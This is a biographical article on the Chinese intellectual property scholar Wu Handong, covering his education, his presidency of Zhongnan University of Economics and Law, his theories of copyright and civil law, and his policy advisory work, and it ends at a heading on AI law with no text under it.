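# Wu Handong: intellectual property scholar, university president and writer on AI law

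## Education, teaching career and university presidency

Wu Handong (吴汉东; Wu is the family name) is a Chinese legal scholar whose main field is intellectual property. He was president of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law (ZUEL), a public university in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, from 2000 until some time after October 2010, and he still holds a senior professorship there. He is known in AI law for writing, late in his career, about whether an AI system can hold legal rights and who owns the texts and pictures it produces, questions he approached from copyright and property law.

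Most of the biographical information about Wu comes from his own university, the Chinese patent office and law schools that invited him to speak. These institutions have a reason to think well of him, so their praise is weak evidence. The dates and job titles they mention in passing are more useful, and they mostly agree.

### The law Wu set out to study

Intellectual property means legal rights over intangible things. Copyright covers works such as novels, songs and software, patents cover inventions, and trademarks cover the signs that distinguish one firm's goods from another's. Wu set out the basics in a survey of thirty years of Chinese research, which he contributed to a volume that Baba (馬場), Wu (呉) and colleagues wrote for the Japan Science and Technology Agency. He took them from the first Chinese monograph on the subject, published in 1986. All three rights are exclusive, so others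 need the owner's permission to use what is protected, and each right applies only in the country whose law grants it. Copyright protects only the original form of expression, so a rival may retell a historian's findings but may not copy the historian's paragraphs.

Zhongnan University of Economics and Law (ZUEL) gives Wu's discipline as civil and commercial law in its list of distinguished staff, and China Vitae, an online database of prominent Chinese people, calls him a professor of civil law. Chinese universities treat intellectual property as part of civil law, which here means the law of relations between private persons, rather than the family of legal systems that grew up in continental Europe. It covers property, binding promises, liability for injuries and the protection of a person's name.

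There is good reason to study intellectual property as part of civil law, since a copyright or a patent is something that a private person owns, sells and sues over. But the rules of ownership developed around land and goods, and they fit intellectual property imperfectly because any number of people can use a song at once, unlike a field. Wu wrote in a survey that research on intellectual property must follow the basic principles of civil law without clinging to its traditional framework.

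Intellectual property and civil law were both young fields in China when Wu started. In the foreword to the Japanese volume, Baba recalls that the last imperial dynasty issued a patent law in 1898, a trademark law in 1904 and a copyright law in 1910, but decades of upheaval and foreign invasion followed. China began again only after the reforms of 1978. Its modern trademark law took effect in 1983, its patent law in 1985 and its copyright law in 1991. The General Principles of the Civil Law, a short statute covering all of civil law, came into force in 1987, and China had no full civil code until 2021. By Wu's account, the first Chinese textbook on intellectual property also dates from 1987, so anyone who took up the subject in the early 1980s had none to learn from.

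### A degree from a university that kept changing its name

Wu comes from Hubei, the province whose capital is Wuhan, and the Japanese volume gives his date of birth as January 1951. China Vitae lists him as a 1982 graduate of the law department of the "Zhongnan Institute of Finance and Economics", but no institution had that name in 1982. A history published by Zhongnan University of Economics and Law explains the discrepancy.

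| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Zhongyuan University opens |
| May 1953 | Two new institutions grow out of its schools: the Zhongnan Institute of Finance and Economics and the Zhongnan College of Politics and Law |
| September 1958 | The two merge, together with a school for legal officials and the law school of Wuhan University, into Hubei University |
| December 1971 | Hubei University becomes a training school of finance and economics |
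| January 1978 | The school takes the name Hubei Institute of Finance and Economics |
| December 1984 | Its law faculty leaves and becomes the Zhongnan Institute of Politics and Law |
| September 1985 | The remainder takes the name Zhongnan University of Finance and Economics |
| 26 May 2000 | The two halves merge again, as ZUEL |

Wu must therefore have taken his degree at the Hubei Institute of Finance and Economics, which China Vitae lists under an older name. He earned it in the law department, which separated from the institute two years later.

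Wu was 31 when he graduated, a fairly common age in his generation because Chinese universities stopped admitting students by examination in 1966 and resumed only at the end of 1977. According to ZUEL, the Hubei institute was among the first to take undergraduates and graduate students again. None of the profiles gives the year Wu enrolled.

They also do not date his first teaching post. The earliest evidence is in ZUEL's list of staff honours, which shows that Wu received a special State Council allowance in 1992 and a place in an education ministry programme for excellent young teachers in 1994. He was therefore teaching by 1994, and probably well before. The list puts him under "Law School", but ZUEL did not exist yet, so his employer was most likely the Zhongnan Institute of Politics and Law, then a separate institution that housed the law faculty.

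In 1995 Wu received a doctorate in law from Renmin University of China, in Beijing. The dates suggest that he was already an established teacher in his forties when he did the work. His subject was fair use, the uses of a copyrighted work that the law allows without permission or payment. China's copyright law had then been in force for four years.

In 1997 the state selected Wu for what ZUEL calls, in English, the National Talents Cultivation Program. Such programs identify researchers the government wants to support. ZUEL lists only two other members of the university under that name, the finance scholar Zhang Zhonghua in 1997 and the philosopher Wang Yuchen in 2014, though others appear under a similarly named project from 2003 onwards. Wu was therefore one of the few people at either of the merging institutions who had this kind of national standing by the time of the merger.

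### President of the merged university

According to China Vitae, Wu became president of ZUEL in 2000, the year the law institute and the finance university merged.

A Chinese public university has two leaders, the president and the secretary of its Communist Party committee, and the secretary is usually the senior one. The Higher Education Law of 1998 puts the president in charge of teaching, research and administration, including hiring staff and drawing up and carrying out the budget. The president works under the leadership of the party committee, which decides the university's general direction, its internal structure and who heads each part of it.

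Today, the president of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law (ZUEL) runs and represents the university but ranks second in its Party committee. The university's *ZUEL Co-established Hubei Provincial Academy of Healthcare Security Reform and Development* (2025) lists Hou Zhenfa as Party secretary, followed by Zhu Fangwei as "President and Deputy Secretary". Five months later, Zhu spoke for the university when it signed an agreement with the provincial agency for state-owned assets, as *ZUEL Launches Research Center with Hubei SASAC for State-owned Assets Reform* (2025) records. The profiles of Wu mention no Party post, so it is unclear whether he was also deputy secretary.

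Wu therefore should not be credited personally with everything that ZUEL did in those years. The first task under his leadership was to make one university out of two, and ZUEL says that since 2000 it has built more than 400 courses that combine economics, law and management. In December 2003 the education authorities approved Wuhan College (武汉学院), a teaching college that ZUEL set up with a private partner. In September 2005 ZUEL entered Project 211, a state programme that gave extra money to about a hundred universities.

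ZUEL's presentation for Hong Kong applicants, made for the 2012 intake, lists the economists Robert Mundell and Clive Granger, both Nobel laureates, as honorary professors appointed in 2006 and 2008. It also includes photographs of Wu shaking hands with national leaders, and one of him and the chief judge of the court in Foshan, a southern city, unveiling a plaque for a student training base.

Wu's own influence is easiest to see in intellectual property. The Japanese volume, whose profile of him runs to July 2009, describes him as both president of ZUEL and director of its Intellectual Property Research Center. The centre became a national key research base in 2004. The Hong Kong presentation lists five key research bases, and the other four, all in economics, finance and employment, are provincial.

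A separate School of Intellectual Property existed by February 2005, according to the curriculum vitae of Zhu Xuezhong, its dean until April 2008, published by Tongji University (同济大学, 2026). Zhu had degrees in engineering and management, had qualified as a patent agent, and kept his post at Huazhong University of Science and Technology while he was dean. He therefore brought technical knowledge of patents that would have been hard to find within a law faculty. During Wu's presidency, the field gained both a national base and a school. Wu also directed one of the university's research centres and was well placed as president to help it, but none of this proves that he used the presidency to favour his own subject.

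Wu became president between the merger on 26 May 2000 and the end of that year, and left office between October 2010 and April 2014. He therefore served for at least nine years and nine months but less than fourteen years. China Vitae gives his term as "2000—", with no closing year. The last firm date in office comes from the Hong Kong presentation, which calls him head of the university in a caption from October 2010. On 23 April 2014, *Intellectual Property Dreamcatcher*, an article from the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) that first ran in its trade newspaper, *China IP News*, called him a "retired former President". The article is gushing, but there was no reason to get this detail wrong. Establishing the exact length of his term would require the education ministry's notices of appointment and removal.

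### Professor again

"Retired" refers only to Wu's presidency. The same CNIPA article describes him as busy with research, teaching and lectures, and his later posts confirm this.

One of them came from Wuhan College, an offshoot that ZUEL had helped to found during his presidency. The college became an independent private university on 1 June 2015 and made Wu an honorary professor and honorary chair of its academic committee the same day, according to An (安) and Wan (万), in *原中南财经政法大学武汉学院正式更名为“武汉学院”*. Their news report gives no year, but other evidence points to 2015. The report places the conversion six years after Chen Yidan, a founder of the internet company Tencent, put money into the college, and the college's backer changed in 2009. A January 2015 notice also still used the college's old name, which began with ZUEL's. The posts look more like a courtesy to a former patron than a working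 job.

Wu remained based at ZUEL, and his hosts introduced him as a senior professor there when he lectured at Wuhan University on 9 April 2019. He spoke about intellectual property in international trade, starting from the trade war between China and the United States. Wuhan University School of Law's *Professor Wu Handong Delivered a Brilliant Speech at the Lecture on Law* lists the students' questions, the first of which was about the legal status of artificial intelligence. By then, it seems, students associated him with that subject even when he lectured on another.

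Zhongnan University of Economics and Law's news report on the Nanhu Forum (2026) gives the fullest recent list of Wu's posts. It describes him as senior Wenlan professor (Wenlan is ZUEL's scheme of distinguished chairs), honorary director of the Intellectual Property Research Center, which Peng Xuelong now directs, and chief expert of a newer research base on technological change and intellectual property. ZUEL has run the forum, a yearly conference on intellectual property, for 22 years, so it began in about 2004, during Wu's presidency. More than 500 people attended in April 2026. Wu gave the keynote speech, and the Wu Handong Foundation for Legal Education was among the co-organisers, a fair sign of his standing, at least in Wuhan.

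On 5 September 2026, aged 75, Wu spoke in Beijing at a symposium honouring Zheng Chengsi, an older scholar whom the speakers counted among the founders of the field in China. Sun Mantao (孙满桃, 2026) reports in *回应数字经济与人工智能新问题，专家学者呼吁深化知识产权理论研究* that Wu said Zheng had trained a whole group of scholars and practitioners, and that Zheng's book *On Intellectual Property* (《知识产权论》) had been very important in building the discipline. Wu's tribute places him in a generation that built the subject together, with at least one senior figure ahead of him, which is a useful corrective to the frequent use of "first" in profiles of him.

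## Wu's theory of intellectual property

In 1987, Wu and Min Feng (闵锋) published *Introduction to Intellectual Property Law* (《知识产权法概论》), which Wu counted as China's first textbook on the subject. Wu wanted one name for the very different things that copyright, patents and trademarks protect, and he chose "intellectual product" (知识产品). Much of his later theory developed from that term.

The best guide to what followed is Wu's survey in the volume by Baba (馬場) and colleagues. Readers need its endnotes because Wu usually credits a view to "some scholars", and the notes often cite Wu himself. More than forty of the 141 notes cite his own work. One of his two examples of books that influenced Chinese lawmakers is *Basic Issues of Intellectual Property* (《知识产权基本问题研究》), which he co-wrote and which won a national publishing prize in 2007. Because Wu took part in the debates he describes, his judgments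 about who won them deserve some caution.

### The intellectual product

Wu (1997) distinguished an intellectual product from its carrier in *无形财产权的若干理论问题* ("Some theoretical questions of incorporeal property"). In these terms, a novel, meaning the story as its author wrote it, is an intellectual product, and a printed copy is only its carrier. Ordinary property law governs the copy, which its buyer may lend, sell or burn. If the buyer burns it, the novel still exists in every other copy, and copyright governs its use.

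Lawyers have not always distinguished a manuscript from the text it contains. In 1774 the British House of Lords heard *Donaldson v Becket*, a case about whether authors' copyright lasted forever. Li Yang (李扬, 2006) writes in *知的財産権の観念について* ("On the concept of intellectual property rights") that one of Lord Apsley's questions to the judges left it unclear whether an author's "work" meant the manuscript or the text.

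In Wu's view, the law must treat a novel differently from a house because a novel has no physical body. People possess a novel by knowing it, so its author cannot lock it up. Use does not wear it out, and a pirate cannot hand it back, which rules out one of the usual remedies for taking property. Nobody can consume it, and it becomes common property when its legal term ends.

A 1993 textbook edited by Zheng Chengsi had instead described intellectual property as special because the right itself was intangible. Wu answered, surely rightly, that all rights are intangible, including a lender's claim to repayment and the ownership of a field, and that copyright differs because the thing it concerns is intangible too.

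He also had a practical reason for wanting a new term. Chinese scholars had earlier spoken of rights in "intellectual achievements" (智力成果) and stressed that money could not measure their value. Wu objected that this hid the fact that these achievements were goods for sale. Party reform documents of the 1980s had recognised technology as a commodity, so his term suited a country that was building markets.

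China Vitae credits Wu as "the first to propose the notion of intellectual good", presumably the same term. But his own 1997 article attributes the proposal to him and some other scholars, and notes that the Belgian jurist Picard had already described intellectual property as a right to use intellectual products. Of the three Chinese books that Wu cites for the term, the 1987 textbook is the oldest. He did not invent the idea, though he may well have been the first in China to build a theory on it.

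Wu also changed his category of intellectual products over time. In the 1980s he listed creativity among its main features, which suits novels and inventions but not trademarks, which can be everyday words. In articles from 2000 and 2003, he divided intellectual products into creations, business signs and commercial credit (a firm's reputation and trading advantages). He now listed their features as objectivity, usefulness and scarcity.

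Other scholars were also revising the definition of intellectual property. Until the mid-1990s most textbooks defined it as exclusive rights in creative results. Liu Chuntian added commercial signs in 1995, and Wu's 1999 textbook added credit. In 2001 Zhang Yumin instead defined it as a right to control information connected with intellectual activity. This definition has the advantage of replacing a list with a single word, since a novel is information and so is a trademark, which identifies the maker of the goods. But information includes things nobody owns, such as the news. Wu's term is similarly broad because he meant it to include results that can never qualify for protection, so a court could not use either term to decide what the law protects.

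The information approach still has supporters. Sun (孙) reports that participants at the September 2026 symposium in honour of Zheng recommended Zheng's theory of "information property" as a guide for revising copyright rules.

Liu raised a more awkward objection in 2003. Wu treats the object of a right (客体) and the thing the right concerns (对象) as one, but Liu argued that they differ. In the case of a novel, the thing is the novel itself, and the object is the set of interests that arises from controlling its use. Chen Jie (陈杰, 2024) defends the distinction in *论知识产权对象与知识产权客体的区分*, separating the knowledge, the ways of using it, the benefit that the law secures and the specific content of the right.

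His simplification is harmless for most purposes, but it causes problems in explaining infringement. Someone who reads a borrowed novel uses the intellectual product without infringing, because copyright does not reserve reading to the author. Wu avoided this problem in a 2000 article, where he argued that an infringer makes unauthorised use of the owner's exclusive rights, which is more exact than saying that the infringer uses the product. This agrees with much of Liu's point, because it means the law protects certain uses of the novel rather than the novel itself.

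### Incorporeal property

In his 1997 article, Wu also proposed a class wider than intellectual property, called incorporeal property, which would cover every right whose object has no physical body. He thought that "intellectual property" had become a poor name for what it covered. Trade names and marks of origin come from commerce rather than learning, and not all intellectual property rights have the features that textbooks ascribe to them. A trade secret has no fixed term, for example, and a scientist's right to credit for a discovery does not stop anyone from using it. The only feature that Wu found in all these rights was that their object is immaterial.

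| Group | Rights that Wu placed in it | What a restaurant chain might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Creative results | Copyright, patents, trade secrets, circuit layouts, new plant varieties | A secret recipe |
| Business signs | Trademarks, trade names, marks of origin | Its name and logo |
| Commercial credit | Franchises, special permission to trade, goodwill | Its reputation with diners |

The chain's accountants might also list leases and land-use rights, which Chinese accounting books of the time counted as intangible assets. Although these look like the other rights on a balance sheet, Wu left them out because they concern physical things, such as an oven or land.

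Commercial credit fits the scheme less well. An authority or another firm grants permission to trade, so it looks like a right rather than the object of a right, and Wu had warned against confusing the two. His 1999 textbook then placed credit within intellectual property, so the wider class added little.

China Vitae also calls Wu the first to examine "rights in business information" and to propose a system of incorporeal property rights. "Business information" is probably a mistranslation of Wu's term for commercial credit (经营性资信). The 1997 article presents the three-part scheme as his own suggestion, but Wu notes that lawyers abroad commonly used the term "incorporeal property rights" for rights in works and inventions before the 1960s.

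### Balance in copyright

Wu's book on fair use, *著作权合理使用制度研究* ("A study of the fair use system in copyright"), came out in 1996, a year after his doctorate on the same subject. According to the profile in the Japanese volume, he won a prize in the first national awards for outstanding doctoral dissertations. The profile does not name the winning work, which was almost certainly his dissertation on fair use.

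Copyright law gives authors exclusive rights but is also supposed to help knowledge spread, and these aims conflict. Wu argued that the law should reconcile the competing interests, and he called this the "spirit of balance". It requires a balance between the copyright owner's rights and duties, between private and public interests, and among the people who create, distribute and use works.

Suppose a teacher photocopies one poem for a class of thirty. The poet loses very little, since few pupils would have bought the collection, and may gain some readers. The publisher, as distributor, loses at most a few sales. The pupils get a text they can mark up, and the public has an interest in their education. The balance therefore favours the teacher. China's Copyright Law reaches the same result by letting teachers make a small number of copies of a published work for classroom use, provided they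 do not publish them. If the teacher copies the whole collection every year, the publisher loses its school market and perhaps its reason to print poetry, so the balance is against the teacher.

In a harder case, such as a teacher who copies a third of the collection, Wu's theory identifies the interests but not how much each should count. Li describes a firmer rule from the legal scholar Gordon, based on John Locke's argument that people own what they produce by their labour, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for everyone else. Gordon concluded that the public should prevail when its entitlement clashes with a creator's claim. This rule settles more disputes than a call for harmony does, but it may give the class less than Wu's balance would, because a new poem takes away nothing that the pupils could read before.

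The idea spread all the same. Feng Xiaoqing, another Chinese scholar, extended it to patents, trademarks and trade secrets in a book of 2006. Wu and Xiao Youdan had applied it to whole countries in 2004. They argued that on the internet developing countries mostly play the part of the public, so fair use helps to decide how freely they can draw on the science and culture of rich ones. Wu (2014) still included the balance of interests when he outlined a distinctively Chinese theory of the subject in *知识产权理论的体系化与中国化问题研究*. (The author's note there gives his native place as Dongxiang in Jiangxi province, whereas China Vitae has Hubei. Chinese biographies often give a family's ancestral home, which may explain the difference.)

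### Private right and public policy

In a 2006 article, Wu argued that intellectual property is a private right for the individual and a public policy choice for the state. As a private right, it is a form of ownership. The preamble to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, also describes it as a private right. It is a policy choice because a government decides whether to protect knowledge, which kinds to protect and how strongly.

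The two descriptions are compatible most of the time. The legislature decides that novels deserve copyright for a set term, and a novelist can then sue a pirate without showing that the lawsuit serves the nation. Li's history of English copyright follows this pattern. The Statute of Anne of 1709 gave authors a private right, but only for fourteen years, with another fourteen if they were still alive. In 1774 the House of Lords voted 22 to 11 against a permanent copyright, largely because it would hinder learning.

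Problems arise when the statute has no rule for a case. In Guangxi, in southern China, a coal miners' newspaper reprinted a weekly television schedule that a broadcasting newspaper had compiled. The trial court found the schedule not original enough for copyright and dismissed the claim. The appeal court agreed that copyright did not apply but protected the compiler because of the labour that went into the schedule. Liang Huixing, a leading civil lawyer, argued for protection on the principle that whoever creates a benefit should enjoy it.

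Yi Jiming (易继明, 2005) argued similarly in *知识产权的观念* ("The concept of intellectual property"), and urged courts to stress the private character of these rights and rely on traditional civil law. Li objected that this would let judges invent new rights, which only statutes should create because the public bears the burden of them. Wu's two levels do not settle the dispute, because they explain the rights a legislature has already created but not whether a court may add another. His emphasis on the state's choice puts him closer to Li.

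How strongly China should protect intellectual property is a question for the policy level, and the scholars in Wu's survey disagree sharply about it. Zheng thought protection was far too weak, while Zhang thought some rules went further than treaties required. Han Yuxiong and colleagues scored the strength of China's protection at 3.19 in 1993 and 4.19 in 2001, close to the United States' 4.52. Wu took a middle position in 2009, writing that China's protection was not low compared with the treaty minimum, but was still weaker than that in developed countries' laws and varied between industries and regions.

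The treaty minimum also limits how much choice countries have. Wu wrote in 2005 that developing countries had to accept strict rules in exchange for trading privileges. In an earlier article he had pointed to the harm to human rights, for instance when a drug patent prevents patients from getting a medicine.

### A place in the civil code

From the late 1990s, when drafting of a civil code began, Chinese scholars argued about whether the code should include intellectual property. If intellectual property is a private right, it belongs there with ownership and contract, but if it also has to follow changing policy, it is easier to keep in separate statutes that the legislature can amend one at a time.

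Zhang and Wang Zhibin wanted the civil code to include a book on intellectual property that would contain general and common rules and leave the existing statutes in place. Cao Xinming held that only a separate intellectual property code could supply principles for the whole field. Wu proposed two steps in an article published in Japan in 2004. The civil code would first set out a few general provisions and leave the copyright, patent and trademark laws alone, and a separate intellectual property code would follow. He had argued in 2003 that general provisions would be easier to apply and would not spoil the code's elegance.

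In another essay, *知识产权编入民法典的模式选择*, Wu compared foreign models for including intellectual property in a civil code. Russia put all its intellectual property law into its code, and Mongolia merged it with the rules on ownership. Italy, Vietnam and Ukraine kept separate legislation and linked it to the code through general principles. In his subtitle, Wu calls for links at "points and surfaces", which places him with this last group.

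In his 2009 survey, Wu claims that lawmakers adopted his proposal for general provisions. Given the date, this can refer only to drafts of the code. The legislature later described its own work as "two steps", but in a different sense. Shen Chunyao (沈春耀, 2018) told lawmakers in *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明* that the first step was the general part of the code, passed in 2017, and the second was the remaining books.

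The Civil Code, which the legislature passed on 28 May 2020, has no book on intellectual property. Zhou Rui, of an intellectual property law centre, told the trade newspaper 中国贸易报 (2020) that 52 articles on intellectual property and technology contracts are spread across several books. Article 123 lists the objects of intellectual property, including works, inventions, trademarks, trade secrets and any others that a statute provides for. It does not name goodwill. The outcome matches the first of Wu's two steps, but other scholars also wanted to keep the separate statutes, so it does not prove that he persuaded anyone. The second step has yet to come, as participants at the 2026 symposium were still discussing amendments to a separate Trademark Law.

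Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2019) argued in *知识产权法与民法的体系定位* against codifying intellectual property law. In his view, copyright, patents and trademarks have too few rules in common, and a code would have more exceptions than rules. Wu's own theory lends this some support, since the only feature he could find in every intellectual property right was an immaterial object. Hu Bo (胡波, 2018) took the opposite view in *知识产权法的形式理性*. He thought the field had too little logical order, and recommended codification and a return to civil law to correct this.

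The Civil Code's clause on punitive damages is a good example of a rule that applies across intellectual property law. It entitles owners to damages beyond their actual loss when someone infringes intentionally and the circumstances are serious. Trademark law already allowed such awards, but the copyright and patent laws did not, and the general clause covered all three. The rule has been harder to use in practice. The same newspaper counted nearly 50,000 trademark judgments over about seven years, of which some 3,000 involved punitive damages, and courts had applied the rule in only 38.

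## Adviser to the Party leadership, ministries and courts

Wu held that each government has to choose how strongly to protect intellectual property. From 2006 or earlier, he had several chances to advise the people who made that choice in China. He lectured to Party leaders, did expert drafting of laws or plans for officials, served as a court consultant, and explained new policy to the public. These roles offer very different amounts of influence. An expert draft gives officials specific wording, which they may still change or ignore. Explaining a policy after it has been issued comes too late to shape it.

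### The Politburo lecture of May 2006

On 26 May 2006 Wu, then president of ZUEL, lectured at the 31st "collective study session" of the Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. The general secretary, Hu Jintao, had started these sessions in December 2002.

Wu was one of two lecturers that day, though the official accounts of his career mention only him. Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, lists Zheng Chengsi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences first and Wu second. The topic included both the international protection of intellectual property and the development of China's own laws and institutions. Wu's profiles give only the second part as his subject, so Zheng may have covered the first.

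A session lasted about two hours. Each lecturer spoke for 40 minutes, the leaders asked questions for half an hour, and Hu summed up in ten minutes. Preparation took about three months. The Party's policy research office chose the topic, and the relevant ministries assembled a team and picked the lecturers, subject to approval by the Party's General Office. The team wrote the lectures together, and sometimes the lecturer was not the main writer. Tanaka Osamu (田中修) adds in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕* ("Inside the Politburo's collective study sessions", 2007) that rival teams sometimes prepared the same topic, partly in case something went wrong. Officials approved the final text and attended two or three rehearsals, where they corrected the lecturers' volume, tone and speed.

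The lecture was therefore not Wu's private advice to the leadership, but the invitation was still a distinction. Only 29 of the 87 lecturers in Lu's list came from universities, and 51 of the 87 came from nine institutions in Beijing, whereas Wu worked at a university in Wuhan.

Hu's closing remarks are better documented than the lectures. According to Xinhua's *Chinese president calls for improvement of IPR system* (2006), Hu said that China should work out a national intellectual property strategy covering creation, management, protection and utilization. He wanted China to own more of the core technology it used and to meet international requirements for protection. He also called for balancing the protection of Chinese innovation with legally borrowing science and technology from abroad. A factory can borrow legally by paying for a licence or by using a foreign invention whose patent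 has expired. Hu's call for balance was close to Wu's concern with how freely developing countries could draw on the knowledge of rich ones, but it was also an obvious concern for any Chinese leader at the time.

The lecture cannot have prompted the national strategy, because work on it had begun sixteen months earlier. Tanaka notes that sessions could come before, during or after a decision. One in April 2003 informed decisions on the SARS epidemic, while Wu's came midway through the government's project. His lecture may have helped the project by showing ministries that Hu cared about it. Lu thinks the sessions were mainly useful for sending this kind of signal, and that their effect on policy was indirect and hard to measure.

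Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, considers the sessions of Hu's time closer to genuine learning than those under Xi Jinping. He cites Zhang Li, an education ministry researcher who lectured in August 2006 and believed that the lecture had an effect, because subsidies for poor rural students rose afterwards. But Zhang was judging his own lecture, and the subsidies might have risen anyway. Gore also finds that scholars gave all the lectures in Hu's first term, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. A professor in Wu's position would probably find it harder to get such an invitation now.

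### The National Intellectual Property Strategy

The strategy was a much larger undertaking than the lecture. Wu describes its organisation in his survey for Baba (馬場) and colleagues. Work began in January 2005, and the group in charge recruited several hundred experts from across the country. They followed a plan known as "20+1", in which twenty studies of separate topics were to supply evidence and arguments for one outline that would set the general direction.

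Politicians and officials ran the process. CNIPA's *Wu Yi chaired the second meeting of the Leading Group* names Vice Premier Wu Yi as the group's head and Tian Lipu as a deputy head who also ran its office. Tian was director of the State Intellectual Property Office (SIPO), as CNIPA was then called. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the outline on 5 June 2008.

CNIPA calls Wu one of the first scholars to propose the idea of an intellectual property strategy and credits him with presiding over the writing of the expert draft. The second claim is more useful because it describes a specific job, and the patent office was in a good position to know who did it. But the profile of Wu in the Japanese volume, which runs to a year after the outline came out, includes the Politburo lecture and leaves out the draft. That would be surprising if he were the main author of the country's new policy,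 so it is more likely that he led the scholars' version of a text that many officials then worked on.

Neither CNIPA nor the Japanese volume quotes the expert draft, so they don't show how much of Wu's wording survived in the adopted outline. The State Council's *Outline of the National Intellectual Property Strategy* (2008) opens with the aim of improving China's capacity to "create, utilize, protect and administer intellectual property". Wu's survey divides the strategy into the same four parts, as Hu did in May 2006 with Wu present. The formula may have come from the scholars, but officials had checked the lectures beforehand and could just as easily have passed it to Wu.

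In his 2009 survey, Wu warned that China filed many patent and trademark applications but was not yet strong in patents and was even weaker in brands. He wanted the government to judge the strategy by how many patents firms used, how well Chinese brands competed abroad, and how much copyright industries added to the economy.

### What happens to an expert draft

In 2010 Wu received a similar commission from the National Development and Reform Commission (which draws up China's economic plans), SIPO and eight other ministries. They asked for an expert draft of the intellectual property plan for 2011–2015, and Wu led the drafting. According to CNIPA, ministries praised the work highly. CNIPA's article is good evidence that the commission existed, but weak evidence of the draft's quality, because SIPO was one of the bodies that ordered it. CNIPA does not say how much of the draft went into the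 plan.

The National Copyright Administration, the agency responsible for revising the Copyright Law, asked three institutions for competing drafts: Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Wu's intellectual property centre at ZUEL. The agency described this procedure in *A Brief Explanation Concerning the “Copyright Law of the People’s Republic of China”* (2012), published by DigiChina, a translation project. CNIPA lists copyright among the laws for which Wu helped with expert drafts, so he very probably worked on the centre's draft.

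The agency received the three texts on the last day of 2011, discussed them with its expert committee in January and wrote its own draft in February. *Third Amendment to the Chinese Copyright Law* (Yu, 2022) covers the official versions from that draft onward.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | The agency starts the revision |
| December 2011 | Three institutions submit expert drafts |
| February 2012 | The agency writes its own draft |
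| March to October 2012 | It releases three successive versions |
| December 2012 | It sends a final version to the State Council |
| June 2014 | The State Council's legislative office releases a draft |
| December 2017 | The agency submits a rewritten draft |
| April and August 2020 | Two more drafts go out for public comment |
| 11 November 2020 | The legislature adopts the amendment |

The law came nearly nine years after the expert drafts, and officials rewrote the text several times in between. One change concerned fair use, the subject of Wu's doctorate. The 2014 draft ended its list of permitted uses with "other circumstances", which would have left room for unforeseen uses. The adopted law allows other circumstances only where laws and administrative regulations provide for them, so a court that wants to permit a new use must find an existing rule that allows it.

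Wu's general ideas may have had more influence than his drafts. In its 2012 explanation, the agency wrote that copyright law must balance the interests of creators, disseminators and the public, and it called this balancing the "basic spirit of modern copyright legislation". This closely resembles Wu's "spirit of balance". The agency could have learned the idea from other Chinese scholars, but the passage still seems to be the best sign that officials had absorbed something Wu taught.

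### Consultant to the highest court and prosecutors

By July 2009 Wu was also a specially appointed consultant to both the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body. The Japanese volume lists these posts without dates. It also lists him as an arbitrator at the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission, a role that involves deciding disputes between companies rather than giving advice.

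The court's consultants serve in panels. Wuhan University School of Law's *Prof. Mo Hongxian Renewed Her Appointment as Invited Advisor* puts the fifth panel at 44 experts, and the court appointed 40 to the sixth in May 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's *Zhang Jun highlights role of specially appointed consultants in promoting justice* (2025). If the panels were of a similar size in Wu's time, he was one of about forty people the judges could consult. No judgment or judicial interpretation (the court's general guidance to lower courts) is known to be based on his advice, so these posts mainly show that the court and the prosecutors respected him.

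### Explaining policy in December 2015

Wu gave his most detailed public account of his policy views in an online interview on 31 December 2015 with the government's website, 中国政府网 (2015). The State Council had just issued a document on turning China into a strong intellectual property country. Wu appeared with Zhang Zhicheng, a SIPO official who described how the government had drafted it. Wu's role was to explain the document, and he praised its measures throughout.

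He repeated his view from 2009 that China was large in intellectual property but not strong. It had led the world in invention patent applications since 2011 and also led in trademarks. In his account, a country first builds up quantity, then improves quality, and finally profits from its patents. He thought quantity had been the right goal at the start, but the government should now count how many patents covered core technology, how many Chinese inventions were patented abroad, how many reached production, and how much innovation added to growth.

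Zhang's figures supported him. Chinese firms held patents in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan on only about an eighth as many inventions as American firms did. Owners of Chinese invention patents kept them in force for about six years on average, which suggests that many were not worth the renewal fees. When the interviewer also raised complaints that companies applied for worthless patents to collect subsidies, Zhang conceded that quality was a problem but defended the earlier growth in numbers.

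Wu cited American import investigations as a warning to Chinese exporters to respect intellectual property and plan their foreign patents before entering a market. Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 allows the United States to block imports that infringe intellectual property or compete unfairly. Wu said that about 150 Chinese firms had faced such investigations over 13 years, and that Chinese firms lost about 60% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for other countries. These figures fit his advice, but they do not prove that Chinese firms copied more, because a firm can also lose if it cannot afford American lawyers or decides not to defend itself. Wu did not separate these cases.

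He was just as firm about protection at home. A patent gives an inventor a period of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention, which is a bad bargain if competitors can copy it with impunity. Wu quoted a saying among business owners that a firm that does not innovate is waiting for death, while one that does is looking for it. He therefore welcomed the document's plans for punitive damages and a higher limit on the compensation that courts can award without proof of the exact loss.

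The 2020 copyright amendment contained both measures and raised that limit from 500,000 to 5 million yuan. This is weak evidence of Wu's influence, because the State Council had already chosen the policy when he spoke in favour of it. Yu links the tougher penalties to Xi's call for them in 2018 and to years of complaints that China compensated owners too little.

A few days later Wu explained the same document to a newspaper. Han Ji (韩霁, 2016), in *“知识产权强国”强在哪?* ("What makes a strong intellectual property country strong?"), introduced him as an expert on the national strategy. Wu said such a country is marked by sound institutions, leading creative ability, advanced industries and a well-governed legal and market environment, almost the same list he had given in the online interview.

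### Honours

*Managing Intellectual Property*, a British trade magazine, named Wu one of the world's fifty most influential people in the field in 2009 and 2011. In April 2009 a Chinese selection named him one of the ten most influential people in the country's intellectual property affairs in 2008. SIPO, the trademark authorities and the copyright authorities gave him a similar title for 2011. His books and articles won first prizes from the justice ministry and the Hubei provincial government, and a second prize from the education ministry.

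The magazine's lists are the strongest evidence of outside opinion, because SIPO had commissioned work from Wu only a year before it honoured him. But the lists are a judgment of his general standing, and the profiles that mention them do not give the magazine's reasons.

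## From intellectual property to AI law

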